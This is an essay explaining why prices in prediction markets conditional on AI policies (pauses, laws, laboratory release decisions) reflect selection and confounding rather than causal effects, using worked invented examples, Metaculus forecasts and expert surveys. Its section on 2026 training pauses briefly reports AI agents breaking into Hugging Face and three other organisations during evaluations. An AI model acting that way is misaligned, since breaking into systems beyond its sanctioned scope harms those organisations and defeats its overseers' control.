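# Selection and confounding in prediction markets conditional on AI policy choices

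## What a conditional market pays and what its price means

A prediction market is an exchange on which people trade contracts that pay out according to a future event. A contract's price serves as a forecast of the event, and anyone who thinks the forecast is wrong can try to profit by correcting it. In a conditional market, bets count only if a stated condition occurs, and the exchange refunds them otherwise. The condition can be a policy, which makes these markets attractive to people who have to choose one. In AI policy, the condition might be a pause in training the most capable models, a new law, or a laboratory's decision to hold back a system, and the event might be a disaster caused by an AI system. Whether the difference between the disaster's price with the policy and its price without it reflects the policy's effect depends on what the contracts pay and what their prices measure.

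### The ordinary contract

The simplest contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. If the contract costs $0.30, a trader who thinks the event's chance is above 30% expects to gain by buying, and one who thinks it is below 30% expects to gain by selling. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, therefore read a price of $0.30 as a forecast of 30%.

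As Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) point out in *Prediction Markets*, that reading assumes that traders are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain. This is reasonable for small stakes, but less safe when the event itself makes traders richer or poorer, as an AI disaster could. People who expect a disaster to leave them worse off may pay more than the odds justify for a dollar they would receive if it happened, much as they do for insurance.

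Bettors also tend to overvalue long shots, which distorts the prices of contracts on rare events. In July 2003, with the S&P 500 share index at 985, traders on the exchange TradeSports offered $5 for a contract that paid $100 if the index ended the year below 600. Wolfers and Zitzewitz estimated from Chicago option prices that the contract was worth about $1. Prices have been more accurate for likelier events. In the last week before four US presidential elections, prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange run by the University of Iowa, differed from the parties' vote shares by about 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2.1 for the final Gallup polls.

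The wording of a contract matters as much as its price. *It's Not On The House* (Adams, 2026) describes about $57 million of trading on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" at the Super Bowl, where she appeared briefly in the background without a microphone. A conditional contract must define two events, so "pause" needs as exact a definition as "disaster". Bettors must also be able to survive the disaster, because a contract that pays only after everyone is dead is worth nothing to its holder, however likely the event.

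### The bet with a refund

Robin Hanson's *Policy Markets* (1996) explained conditional markets using that year's US presidential election. In one market, people would bet on whether the country would go to war, and the bets would be "called off" if Bill Clinton lost. In a second market, the same bets would be called off if he won. Each market in the pair is an arm. If an arm's condition fails, its bets are void, meaning the exchange cancels them and returns the money.

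In this invented example, a government is considering a pause in AI training, and none of the distortions above apply, so prices are exact probabilities. Traders put the chance of a pause at 20% and the chance of a specified AI-caused disaster, whether or not there is a pause, at 10.4%. In the "if there is a pause" arm, the disaster contract trades at 16 cents, and a trader buys one. If the pause goes ahead and the disaster follows, she collects $1, a profit of 84 cents. If the pause goes ahead without a disaster, she loses her 16 cents. If there is no pause, she gets her 16 cents back, even if the disaster happens.

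The table sets her bet beside a purchase in the other arm, where the price is 9 cents.

| What happens (invented example) | Chance | Gain on "disaster if there is a pause", bought at 16 cents | Gain on "disaster if there is no pause", bought at 9 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, disaster | 3.2% | +84 cents | 0 (void) |
| Pause, no disaster | 16.8% | −16 cents | 0 (void) |
| No pause, disaster | 7.2% | 0 (void) | +91 cents |
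| No pause, no disaster | 72.8% | 0 (void) | −9 cents |

Because of the refund, only the top two rows matter to a trader in the pause arm. Those rows add up to 20%, and disaster accounts for 3.2 of those 20 points, or 16%. At a price of 16 cents, her expected gain equals her expected loss, so 16 cents is the fair price. This price doesn't depend on how likely the pause is. A trader who thinks a pause very unlikely has no reason to offer less for the contract, though she may not want to tie up her money in a bet that will probably be void.

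Some conditional contracts give no refund if the condition fails, so their prices have to be divided by the probability of the condition before they can be compared. In January 2004 the Iowa exchange listed contracts on the Democrats' share of the presidential vote that paid nothing if the named candidate lost the party's nomination. The contract for John Kerry cost 34.4 cents and the one for John Edwards 8.2 cents. The gap mostly reflected their chances of winning the nomination, which were 68.6% for Kerry and 14.8% for Edwards. Wolfers and Zitzewitz divided each price by that chance and got an expected Democratic vote share of 50.1% with Kerry as the nominee and 55.4% with Edwards. In the invented example, a contract on "pause and disaster" without a refund would trade at 3.2 cents, and dividing by the 0.20 probability of a pause gives the same 16% as before.

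Forecasting platforms use the same structure without trading. Metaculus asks users for a forecast under each condition and scores only the forecast whose condition came true (*Introducing Conditional Pairs*).

### Working out the missing arm

Often only one arm exists. Three prices are enough to compute the other. Write A for the pause and Y for the disaster, P(Y) for the probability of Y, and P(Y | A) for the probability of Y given A. The overall chance of disaster is made up of the disasters that come with a pause and those that come without one. Take away the first group, divide by the chance of no pause, and the result is

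P(Y | not A) = [P(Y) − P(A) × P(Y | A)] / [1 − P(A)]

With the invented prices this is (0.104 − 0.20 × 0.16) / 0.80 = 0.072 / 0.80 = 0.09, the 9% in the table.

Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) applies the calculation to a real play-money market. The market's users put the chance of a nuclear weapon being launched in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. No market covered the case where NATO didn't declare one, but other markets gave a 5% chance of the declaration and a 6% chance of a launch overall. Combined with the 18%, these imply a 5.4% chance of a launch without a no-fly zone.

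The three prices have to come from contracts with the same definitions and deadline. Errors also grow as the condition becomes more likely, because the formula divides by the chance that it fails. In the invented example, where the chance of a pause is 20%, an overall price that is one percentage point too high adds 1.25 points to the estimate for the missing arm. If the chance of a pause were 90%, the same error would add ten points. When both arms trade, the formula can be used to check their prices. In the example, 20% of 16 plus 80% of 9 is 10.4, which matches the overall price.

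### How a trader earns money by correcting a forecast

A question about one AI law may interest too few people for buyers and sellers to find each other. A sponsor who wants a forecast can instead pay forecasters using a scoring rule, a formula that sets each forecaster's payment based on her forecast and the outcome.

The obvious scoring formula rewards exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a score equal to the probability that the forecaster put on the actual outcome. Someone who believes the chance of disaster is 16% and reports that can expect a score of 0.16 × 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.84, or about 0.73. If she reports zero instead, she can expect 0.84.

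Wang and Pfeiffer call a scoring rule proper if no other report has a higher expected payment than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. The quadratic rule, also known as the Brier rule after the author of a 1950 article on weather forecasts, is strictly proper. For a yes-or-no event one can write it as

score = 1 − (y − r)²

where r is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Take the same forecaster, who believes 16%. An honest report earns her 1 − 0.84² = 0.2944 if the disaster happens and 1 − 0.16² = 0.9744 if it does not, so on average 0.8656. A report of 30% earns her 0.846 on average. She gives up 0.0196, which is the square of the 0.14 by which she shaded the truth, and the same holds for any belief and any report: the expected cost of a misstatement is its square.

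A single expert can be paid in this way, but paying everyone in a crowd for the same news would be expensive. Hanson's solution, described in *Conditional Markets*, was the market scoring rule. There is one shared forecast, which anyone may change at any time, and each person who changes it receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one. Suppose the sponsor of the pause arm multiplies all scores by $1,000, and a trader moves the forecast chance of disaster from 10% to 16%. If the pause and the disaster both happen, she receives $104.40. If the pause happens without the disaster, she owes $15.60. If there is no pause, the change is void. Given a pause, she expects to make $3.60 if she believes the new forecast and to lose $3.60 if she believes the old one.

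Most traders buy contracts from an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and raises it as people buy, rather than dealing directly with a scoring rule. Both arrangements give traders the same profits and losses. To move the price from 10 to 16 cents, a trader buys 120 contracts at an average of 13 cents, for $15.60. If the contracts pay out, she collects $120, a profit of $104.40. Wang and Pfeiffer credit Chen and Pennock with the equations that link the two arrangements, and Chen and Vaughan with the proof that every strictly proper scoring rule has a matching market maker. The sponsor's total payment is also limited, because the scores of the forecasts between the first and the last cancel out. If the opening forecast is 10%, the sponsor pays at most $810.

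All this gives a trader an incentive to report her true forecast as long as that forecast doesn't influence which arm will count. When the policy choice depends on the prices, an ordinary scoring rule can fail to provide that incentive.

### Advising a decision and making it

In an advisory market, the decision maker may consult or ignore the prices. A government could see a 16% chance of disaster with a pause and 9% without one, ask its own experts why the prices differ, and pause anyway. In a decision market, a rule announced beforehand turns the final prices into a choice. The simplest is the max rule, which always selects the option with the highest forecast chance of success. If success means avoiding the disaster, the invented prices give the pause an 84% chance and the alternative 91%, so the max rule rules out the pause regardless of why the prices differ.

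Both kinds go back to the 1999 article "Decision Markets" by Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. He has since written on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the article explained how market estimates conditional on a decision could advise that decision, so his term includes purely advisory markets. In *My Best Idea* (2026), on the same blog, he dates the idea to 25 April 1996, when he posted *Policy Markets*. Wang and Pfeiffer include the decision rule in their definition. Their narrower definition is more useful because a binding rule changes what traders can gain by moving a price.

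Hanson later proposed a system of government based on the binding version. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* describes this system, known as futarchy, in which elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and a policy would become law when market prices clearly implied that it would raise that measure. No country has adopted futarchy, but some online organisations that manage pooled cryptocurrency use decision markets. *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, from the cryptocurrency investment firm Galaxy, counts 22 such organisations, with a combined $50.5 million.

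### Observing a pause and bringing one about

To tell whether the difference between 16% and 9% means that a pause raises the risk of disaster, we need to distinguish two probabilities that people conflate in ordinary speech.

P(Y | A) is the probability of Y given that A is observed. Among the possible futures in which there is a pause, it is the share in which the disaster happens.

P(Y | do(A)) is the probability of Y if A is brought about by an outside intervention, which "do" standardly denotes. Here, the intervention imposes the pause regardless of what the government would otherwise have chosen, and changes nothing that came before it.

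A passer-by who sees a fire engine outside a house has good reason to think the house is on fire. But sending an engine to a house picked at random does not start a fire, and the engine's presence there is not evidence of one.

The causal effect of the pause, the difference it makes when everything that led to it is held fixed, is P(Y | do(A)) − P(Y | do(not A)). The contracts don't price either of these probabilities, because an exchange pays or refunds based on whether there was a pause and whether there was a disaster, regardless of why the government acted. The 16% is P(Y | A) and the 9% is P(Y | not A).

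Writers on these markets have not always distinguished conditional probabilities from causal effects. In 1996, Hanson called the gap between his two war prices directly relevant to whether to re-elect Clinton. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that a pair of refundable contracts on the price of oil could have shown the expected effect of ousting Saddam Hussein, but a page later they warn that the scenarios in which a condition comes true are not a random sample. Dynomight objects that conditional markets give only conditional probabilities. If a government paused because it had seen evidence of danger, the seven-point gap between the invented prices could appear even if the pause made the disaster less likely.

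## Why the price differs from the effect of the policy

To see how a helpful pause could produce the invented prices of 16% and 9%, we need to know when the government pauses.

### A hundred possible worlds

Suppose the next few years could go in 100 equally likely ways. In 25 of these worlds, a serious AI incident, short of the disaster, happens before the government decides whether to pause AI development. The incident alarms voters, and the government pauses in 15 of the 25. In the 75 worlds without an incident, it pauses in only 5. An incident is also a sign that AI systems are more dangerous than people had hoped. After an incident, the chance of the disaster is 30% without a pause and 20% with a pause. Without an incident, the chance is 6% without a pause and 4% with a pause.

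| Invented example | Worlds | Chance of disaster | Expected disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident, pause | 15 | 20% | 3.0 |
| Incident, no pause | 10 | 30% | 3.0 |
| No incident, pause | 5 | 4% | 0.2 |
| No incident, no pause | 70 | 6% | 4.2 |

The expected number of disasters is 3.2 in the 20 worlds with a pause and 7.2 in the 80 worlds without one, so the conditional price of a disaster is 16% if there is a pause and 9% if there isn't.

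The causal effect of a pause is the difference between the risk if all 100 worlds paused and the risk if none did. If all of them paused, we should expect 5 disasters in the 25 worlds with an incident and 3 in the other 75, for a risk of 8%. If none did, we should expect 7.5 and 4.5, for a risk of 12%. A pause therefore cuts the risk by a third, whether or not there has been an incident. Someone who mistook the prices for effects would conclude that a pause nearly doubles the risk.

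The difference between the prices has the wrong sign because the government mostly pauses in worlds that are already dangerous. An incident came before 75% of the pauses, but before only 12.5% of the decisions not to pause. This is called selection, which means that the worlds in which someone makes a choice differ from the worlds in which they don't. The incident is a confounder, something that affects both the choice and the outcome.

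Write C for the incident and, as before, A for the pause and Y for the disaster. Then

P(Y | A) = P(C | A) × P(Y | A, C) + P(not C | A) × P(Y | A, not C) = 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 4% = 16%

P(Y | do(A)) = P(C) × P(Y | A, C) + P(not C) × P(Y | A, not C) = 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 4% = 8%

Both lines contain the same two risks, 20% and 4%. The price weights them by how common incidents are among pauses, and the causal figure weights them by how common incidents are overall. (The causal formula is this short only because the example has a single confounder.)

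Selection distorts the price of the less likely choice more. The pause price is 8 points too high, while the no-pause price is only 3 points too low. Most worlds have no pause, so the worlds without one can't differ much from worlds in general, but the 20 worlds with a pause can. If the government paused equally often in worlds with and without an incident, selection wouldn't distort either price. With pauses in 5 of the 25 incident worlds and 15 of the other 75, a fifth of each, the prices would be 8% and 12%.

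### Splitting the gap

The seven-point gap between the prices is the sum of a real effect and a difference that would exist without any pause. To separate them, take the 20 worlds that pause and ask how risky they would have been if the government had not paused. Fifteen of them would have had a 30% risk and five a 6% risk, which averages 24%. So

16 − 9 = (16 − 24) + (24 − 9) = −8 + 15 = 7

The pause lowers the risk by 8 points in the worlds where it happens. But those worlds started out 15 points riskier than the rest, so they are still 7 points riskier after the pause, which hides its benefit.

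For the general formula, write Y₁ for a disaster that would happen with a pause and Y₀ for one that would happen without a pause. Each world has an answer for both, although nobody can ever observe more than one of them. Then

P(Y | A) − P(Y | not A) = [P(Y₁ | A) − P(Y₀ | A)] + [P(Y₀ | A) − P(Y₀ | not A)]

The bracket containing Y₁ is the effect of the pause in the worlds that pause, and the other bracket is the difference in baseline risk. The same formula applies to a medical treatment or a training course. *difference in means* derives the formula by adding and subtracting the outcome that the treated group would have had without treatment, and calls the baseline difference "selection bias".

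Removing the selection bias from the gap leaves −8 points, but the average effect across all 100 worlds is only −4. The pause does more good in dangerous worlds, and the government tends to pause in those. In the 80 worlds that don't pause, a pause would have lowered the risk by only 3 points, from 9% to 6%. *Unconfoundedness*, a chapter of Scott Cunningham's textbook on causal inference, treats this difference in effects as a separate bias, and explains that a simple comparison has both biases unless who gets treated is independent of how people would fare with or without treatment. A figure close to −8 is relevant to a government reviewing its usual practice of pausing after incidents, while −4 is relevant to one that must commit itself before it knows whether an incident will happen.

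Someone who sees only the two prices can't do this arithmetic, because it also requires the 24% risk that the pausing worlds would have had without a pause. No exchange can provide a price for that risk, because it can't settle a contract on an event in a world that didn't happen.

### Why informed and honest traders leave the gap in place

The example does not require anyone to be ignorant or dishonest. If every trader knew the full table and the disaster contract in the pause arm traded at 8 cents, the causal figure, buyers would expect to make 8 cents on each contract that counts, because disasters follow 16% of pauses. They would keep buying until the price reached 16 cents. In the other arm, a price of 12 cents would attract sellers until it fell to 9. A forecaster paid by the quadratic scoring rule, with scores multiplied by $1,000 as before, would earn $6.40 less on average in the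 event of a pause if she reported the causal 8% instead of 16%. She earns the most by honestly reporting the conditional probability, because the rule pays her for accuracy about that probability.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015), a post on the online forum LessWrong, makes this argument with an imaginary US election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush. Voters set up a market to find out whether electing Clinton would make a North Korean nuclear attack more likely. There are seven equally likely states of the world, and everyone knows what happens in each. Kim Jong-un stays in power in four of them and attacks in two of those four, whoever wins the election. The chance of an attack is therefore 2/7 whether someone imposes Clinton or Bush.

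Clinton wins in three of the seven possible states of the world and Bush in four, and each wins in one of the two states with an attack. The probability of an attack is therefore 1/3 if Clinton wins and 1/4 if Bush wins. Prices would favour Bush even though every trader knows that the election makes no difference to whether an attack happens. Kim's survival is the confounder, since Clinton wins in half the states in which Kim stays in power and a third of those in which Kim falls. The discrepancy requires only a link between Kim's fate and the election result, although several commenters found the story contrived.

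The contracts in the post pay nothing if their candidate loses, but refunding those bets would not have solved the problem. A refund lets traders ignore the worlds in which their bet is void, so the price reflects only a selected group of worlds. Anders_H recalls in the comments that he once claimed in a talk that called-off bets solve the problem, and that another member of his discussion group corrected him.

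He also suggests testing whether the method still finds an effect when the policy is assumed to have none. In the pause example, a pause with no effect would leave the risk at 30% after an incident and 6% otherwise. The prices would be 24% with a pause and 9% without, so the entire 15-point gap would come from selection.

One commenter objected that if Kim fell before the election, traders would know by the time anyone voted, and the prices would adjust. Anders_H agreed that the bias should shrink as the decision approaches. In the pause example, once an incident is public knowledge, the prices move to 20% with a pause and 30% without, and the difference between them matches the pause's actual effect. But some confounders stay hidden until the decision is made. Anders_H imagines a referendum on a 70% income tax, held on the same day that Bernie Sanders runs for president. Even if Sanders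 has no influence on the referendum, the same voters decide both, and nobody knows how left-wing the electorate is until the exit polls.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson says the danger arises when traders set a price, information then comes out, and the decision maker uses that information to decide. Someone reading a price can therefore ask what the decision maker might know when deciding that traders don't know now.

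### Looking for selection behind a price

To find sources of selection, an analyst first lists the reasons this decision maker might make this choice. Some of these reasons would change the chance of the disaster even if the policy did nothing. In a diagram where an arrow means "affects", each such reason has one arrow to the policy and another to the disaster. Any route from a reason to the disaster that doesn't pass through the policy is a source of selection.

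The bias makes the policy look more dangerous than it is when the same factor makes both the policy and the disaster more likely, and safer than it is when the factor makes the policy more likely but the disaster less likely.

An unlikely choice is usually made only after something unusual happens, and that event may also affect the outcome. In 2004, prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets suggested that John Edwards would be the Democrats' strongest nominee, but also that he was unlikely to be nominated. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets*, point out that to come from behind he would probably have needed a very good campaign or a shift in public opinion towards his message, and either would also have helped him in the general election. The price therefore didn't show that he would do well if delegates nominated him because of the price.

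The incident in the pause example is a common cause that makes both a pause and a disaster more likely, so the pause looks worse than it is. Other common causes make a policy look better than it is. For example, if AI companies are already cautious, they may not fight a safety law, which makes the law more likely to pass, and their caution also makes a disaster less likely.

With the same risks as before, prices can greatly overstate the benefit of a pause. Suppose that the government treats an incident as evidence that foreign rivals are catching up, and so never pauses after one. All 20 pauses then fall in the 75 worlds without an incident. The disaster trades at 4% with a pause and 13.5% without, so the pause appears to cut the risk by 9.5 points, more than twice its true average effect of 4 points. A pause that had no effect would appear to cut the risk by 7.5 points.

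Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe another common cause, from the 2004 US presidential campaign. Economic news moved both the S&P 500 share index and the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election. When a disappointing jobs report came out three weeks before the vote, the Bush contract fell by 1.5 points and S&P futures by about 0.5%. Some commentators wrongly inferred from the correlation that a Bush victory would raise share prices by about 20%.

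On election day, the news was about votes. Leaked exit polls favouring John Kerry pushed the Bush contract from 55 to 30 and the index down by 1%. The count then lifted the contract above 90 and the index by about 1.5%. These movements imply that a Bush victory was worth between 2.5% and 4% to the index, at most about a fifth of the commentators' figure. The commentators compared two ordinary prices over time rather than the two arms of a conditional market, but the confounding works the same way.

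People often adopt a policy because they expect the outcome it is meant to prevent. Dynomight imagines a climate treaty that has no effect. Emissions rise, the climate changes in frightening ways, the public demands action, and the treaty becomes law. Emissions are then more likely to have risen in worlds with the treaty than in worlds without it.

If the deadline for the choice falls before the period in which the outcome counts, the outcome can't cause the choice, but a forecast of the outcome still can. Warning signs can lead to a forecast of disaster, and so to a pause, and can also lead to the disaster itself. A laboratory might hold back a system because its staff expect it to do harm. Holding systems back then looks dangerous, and releasing them looks safe, because the laboratory releases the ones it expects to be harmless. A forecast causes no bias if traders already share it. The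 bias comes from forecasts that may change between the reading of the price and the choice.

A choice can also look better than it is if people tend to make it when they expect a good outcome. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggested in 2004, as one possible explanation for Edwards's high price, that he might be thin-skinned and likely to drop out if the Democrats seemed set to lose. He would then tend to win the nomination when conditions favored any Democrat.

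Dynomight gives a more extreme example, based on the blogger Scott Alexander's proposal to let people bet on whether he would reinstate a banned commenter if he read that person's appeal. If an assistant forwards him only the appeals with at least an 80% chance of success, every appeal, however bad, will trade at 80% or more, because bets on an appeal are void unless the assistant forwards it.

**What the decision maker knows.** A laboratory may have unpublished test results, and a government may have secret intelligence. Such hidden facts affect both the choice and the outcome. If the government in the pause example kept incidents secret, the prices would stay at 16% and 9% until it announced its decision. The government would know whether the risk was 20% with a pause and 30% without, or 4% with a pause and 6% without, and that pausing was safer in either case.

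Private knowledge of danger makes a protective policy look worse, while private knowledge of how well the policy would work usually makes it look better. If a government passes a licensing law only when its advisers have privately found that companies will comply, the price conditional on the law passing reflects the law's effect when companies comply. A government that passed the law without checking would get less benefit from it.

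The problem of a decider who knows more than the traders was the first of these to appear in the literature on decision markets. Hanson's *Decision Markets* (1999), the slides for a talk at George Mason University, diagrams it under the heading "Trouble: More-Informed Decider", and his later blog post *Decision Selection Bias* explains the diagram. A company is choosing whether to dismiss its chief executive. Each point in an oval stands for a pair of share values, one if the executive goes and one if the executive stays. Traders know only that the truth is somewhere in the oval, with every point equally likely, while the company knows the exact point and takes the better option. Traders therefore value the shares "if dismissed" by averaging over only the points at which the company would dismiss, and "if kept" by averaging over the rest. The average over the whole oval favours dismissal,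 but the two conditional prices favour keeping the executive.

Hanson designed this oval as a worst case. He says other shapes mostly don't reverse the advice, and concludes that the problem is rare. His conclusion is less reassuring for AI policy because his diagram assumes that a well-informed decision maker always takes the better option. In the pause example, pausing is the better option in all 100 worlds, but the government pauses in only 20 of them, mostly when an incident has frightened voters. Political decisions often respond to how bad things are rather than how much a policy would help, which produces large differences in baseline risk between worlds with and without the policy.

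In slides from 2002, Hanson related the bias to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory about whether to judge a choice by what it reveals or only by what it causes. *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* (2026) credits Caspar Oesterheld with noticing in 2017 that futarchy follows evidential decision theory, meaning it picks the option that would be the best news.

**What the choice reveals about the decision maker.** In play-money markets, the price of a nuclear launch was 18% with a no-fly zone in Ukraine and 5.4% without one. The obvious explanation, which Dynomight thinks is probably right, is that the zone would make NATO and Russian planes clash over Ukraine, and the conflict would escalate. But these prices could also arise if the zone itself had no effect on the odds of a launch. Nobody knows exactly how bold NATO's leaders are, and declaring a no-fly zone would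 show that they are bold. Bold leaders might also send tanks, which might clash with Russian tanks and lead to a launch. Boldness would then cause both the zone and the launch.

Here selection makes an aggressive choice look more dangerous and a cautious one look safer. If a laboratory delays a release, traders learn that its managers are careful and will probably also guard their next system well. The price conditional on a delay therefore includes the benefit of that later care, which a reckless laboratory that delayed once, under pressure, would not get.

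Actions taken after a policy is adopted can reflect selection, but they can also be part of the policy's effect. If NATO sends tanks because it needs to defend a no-fly zone it has declared, the tanks are part of the zone's effect. They are not part of it if the same leaders would have sent tanks without the zone, yet the market price can be the same in both cases.

*Decision Selection Bias* argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision depends on information that the prices don't reflect. For the no-fly zone, that claim holds only if "information" includes the leaders' temperament. Leaders don't consult their temperament as they would an intelligence report, but it affects their choice in the same way.

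The price can reflect other measures adopted alongside the policy. Public alarm that leads a government to pause AI training may also lead it to inspect laboratories, which reduces the risk of disasters. The price in the market conditional on a pause then includes the benefit of the inspections, so the pause looks more effective than it is. Harmful measures bias the price the other way. If pauses usually come with an exemption for a hurried military programme, the pause looks worse than it would alone.

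The price can differ from the effect of a pause even when the decision maker knows nothing that traders don't. Suppose a single bill contains both a pause and inspections, and everyone has read it. The "if there is a pause" price is then the price conditional on the whole bill passing. A legislator voting on the bill can use it to estimate the effect of the whole package, provided there is no other selection, but a minister considering a pause without inspections cannot use it to estimate the effect of the pause alone.

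## Checking forecasts about AI pauses, laws and laboratory decisions

Paired forecasts on AI policy are scarce. Polymarket and Kalshi, where people bet real money, appear to have no pair of markets on the chance of an AI disaster with and without a pause. Manifold, where people bet play money, has had a market on whether AI companies will pause, but it doesn't forecast outcomes with and without one. Most of the available pairs come from Metaculus, whose users submit forecasts instead of trading, or from surveys of experts. Nobody can profit by correcting the median answer to a survey, so an error there can last longer than an error in a price. But selection affects both surveys and markets, because a forecaster who imagines a world with a policy also has to imagine how it got that policy.

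Some forecasts cover only the condition. In June 2026, 110 Metaculus users together gave a 5% chance that the US and China would sign a treaty before 2030 to limit artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. That question doesn't include forecasts of disaster with and without a treaty, and an overall forecast of disaster can't replace them. If the overall forecast were 10.4%, as in the invented example, the risk without a treaty would be 10.9% if no world with a treaty ended in disaster, and 5.7% if every world with one did. The risk without a treaty therefore falls in a range of about five points, but the risk with one, which a negotiator would most want to know, could be anything from 0 to 100%.

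### Three pairs from Metaculus

The table gives three pairs with their short titles. One side of each pair is void.

| Condition | Outcome | Forecast if yes | Forecast if no | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "US restricts compute before 2026?" (resolved no) | "Date AIs Capable of Developing AI Software" | 13 July 2028 (void) | 10 April 2027 | 12 |
| "US TikTok ban or forced sale?" (resolved yes) | "US-China AI Treaty?" | 1% (resolved no) | 5% (void) | 11 |
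| "LLM passes ARA before 2025?" (resolved no) | "LLM training paused for dangerous capability?" | 3% (void) | 1% (resolved no) | 28 |

Metaculus has one forecast that assumes a restriction on compute (the processing power needed to train and run AI systems) and one that assumes no restriction. The two are 15 months apart, which looks like an estimate of the delay a restriction would cause.

The 15 months could understate or overstate the restriction's effect, depending on why the US restricted compute by the end of 2025. Officials might have come to believe that powerful AI was close. If they were right, AI in those worlds would have arrived early without the restriction, so the 15 months understate the delay. For example, if it would have arrived six months earlier than in the other worlds, the restriction must have delayed it by 21 months for it to arrive 15 months later. Alternatively,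 a conflict over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, might have led the US to ration them. A chip shortage would slow AI even without a restriction. If the shortage accounted for six of the 15 months, the restriction would account for only nine.

The short title also fits both a limit on American training runs and a ban on selling chips abroad, and the ban might not slow American companies at all. Anyone using the forecast would have to check the full resolution criteria. The accuracy of the July 2028 forecast can never be checked, and these 12 people's answers show at most that they would have taken news of a restriction as a reason to expect such AI later.

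In the Metaculus pair on an AI treaty, the forecast chance of a treaty is 1% if the US bans TikTok or forces its sale, and 5% if it does neither. A ban or forced sale might cause some of this gap by angering the Chinese government. But relations between the US and China affect both the TikTok decision and the chance of a treaty, and they could produce the whole gap.

To see how, suppose that what happens to TikTok makes no difference to a treaty. If relations are warm, a treaty has a 10% chance, and if they are cold, it has none. Relations are warm in half of the worlds without a ban or sale and in a tenth of the worlds with one. The forecasts would then be 5% and 1%, exactly as on Metaculus. (These chances are invented, and many others would fit equally well.)

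The condition also combines two events, a ban and a sale. Chinese officials might resist a ban but agree to a sale as part of a wider bargain, which could make an AI treaty more likely.

The condition came true and there was no treaty, but this barely tests the forecast. Under the quadratic rule, a forecast of 1% scores 0.9999 when the event doesn't happen, and a forecast of 5% scores 0.9975. Even a long record of accurate forecasts conditional on a ban or sale would not have shown what would have happened without one. The pair of forecasts is still of some use to a diplomat, who can treat a ban as a bad sign for cooperation on AI without believing that the ban reduced cooperation.

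### How companies and governments come to pause

In the third pair in the table, a pause is the outcome and a sign of danger is the condition. The sign is a large language model (LLM) passing a test of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), the ability of an AI system to copy itself to other computers, get resources and keep itself running without human help. Metaculus forecasters thought a pause was three times as likely if an LLM passed such a test as if none did.

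This pair gives a rough measure of the selection behind a pause, though it can't show what a pause would do. If a model passes the test in one world in ten, and a pause is three times as likely in those worlds as in the others, they account for a quarter of all pauses. A forecast of disaster "if there is a pause" then has to give the dangerous worlds two and a half times their normal weight. That weight is the same whether passing the test causes the pause or merely tends to come with it.

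The ratio of three is uncertain because Metaculus displays whole percentages, and the unrounded forecasts could differ by a factor of 1.7 to 7. In the invented example, the government is nine times as likely to pause after an incident, so selection there is stronger than these forecasters expected.

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training in 2026 after their own systems caused trouble. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, and on 31 August it wrote that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Suppose someone had opened a market in June on whether a disaster would happen "if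 OpenAI pauses training this summer". Traders would have had to allow for an event like the Hugging Face attack, which was alarming in itself and also made a pause more likely. The price would therefore have made pausing look more dangerous than it is.

Release decisions depend more on private information. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal safety tests. If a company releases only the models that pass such tests, a low market price for a serious accident "if the model is released" is not a reason to release a model that failed.

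Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models, took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If Anthropic did pause, traders could infer both that its staff had seen a danger and that the company was well ahead. The danger would raise the forecast chance of disaster, but the lead would probably lower it, because a company that is well ahead has less reason to rush its next model. A company in third place that paused because the market price favored a pause would not have the benefit of that lead.

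The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from LEAP, a panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters whom the institute surveys repeatedly. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Panellists who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that AI had become dangerously capable. Those who expected a later one argued that restraint by companies makes government action less necessary.

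Both arguments imply that restrictions will look worse than they are. If governments step in because models have become dangerous, restrictions will occur in worlds that were already riskier. The same is true if governments step in only where companies are reckless, and unrestricted releases will then look safe partly because the companies behind them were careful. A government that left a reckless company alone because unrestricted releases looked safe would be relying on evidence about more careful companies.

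Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Because Anthropic had already released them, the institute ruled that the order did not count as restricting a release. If a conditional market used the same wording and no other order met its terms, a world with this restriction would fall in the "no restriction" arm, even though the policy is much like the one traders meant to compare that arm with.

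### What the expert surveys can support

An advocate of a pause might want to quote a pair of forecasts from the same LEAP survey. The experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2050 at 1% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. By 2100, the figures are 2% and 10%.

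The survey figures don't show that a pause would cut the risk by four-fifths, and they probably overstate what it would achieve. AI progress might be slow because the technology turns out to be hard to improve, in which case no company or country has very powerful systems. A pause in one country, however, could leave its rivals' systems as powerful as ever, and the government might have ordered it because of a frightening discovery. Worlds in which a pause slows AI are therefore probably more dangerous than the average world with slow AI progress.

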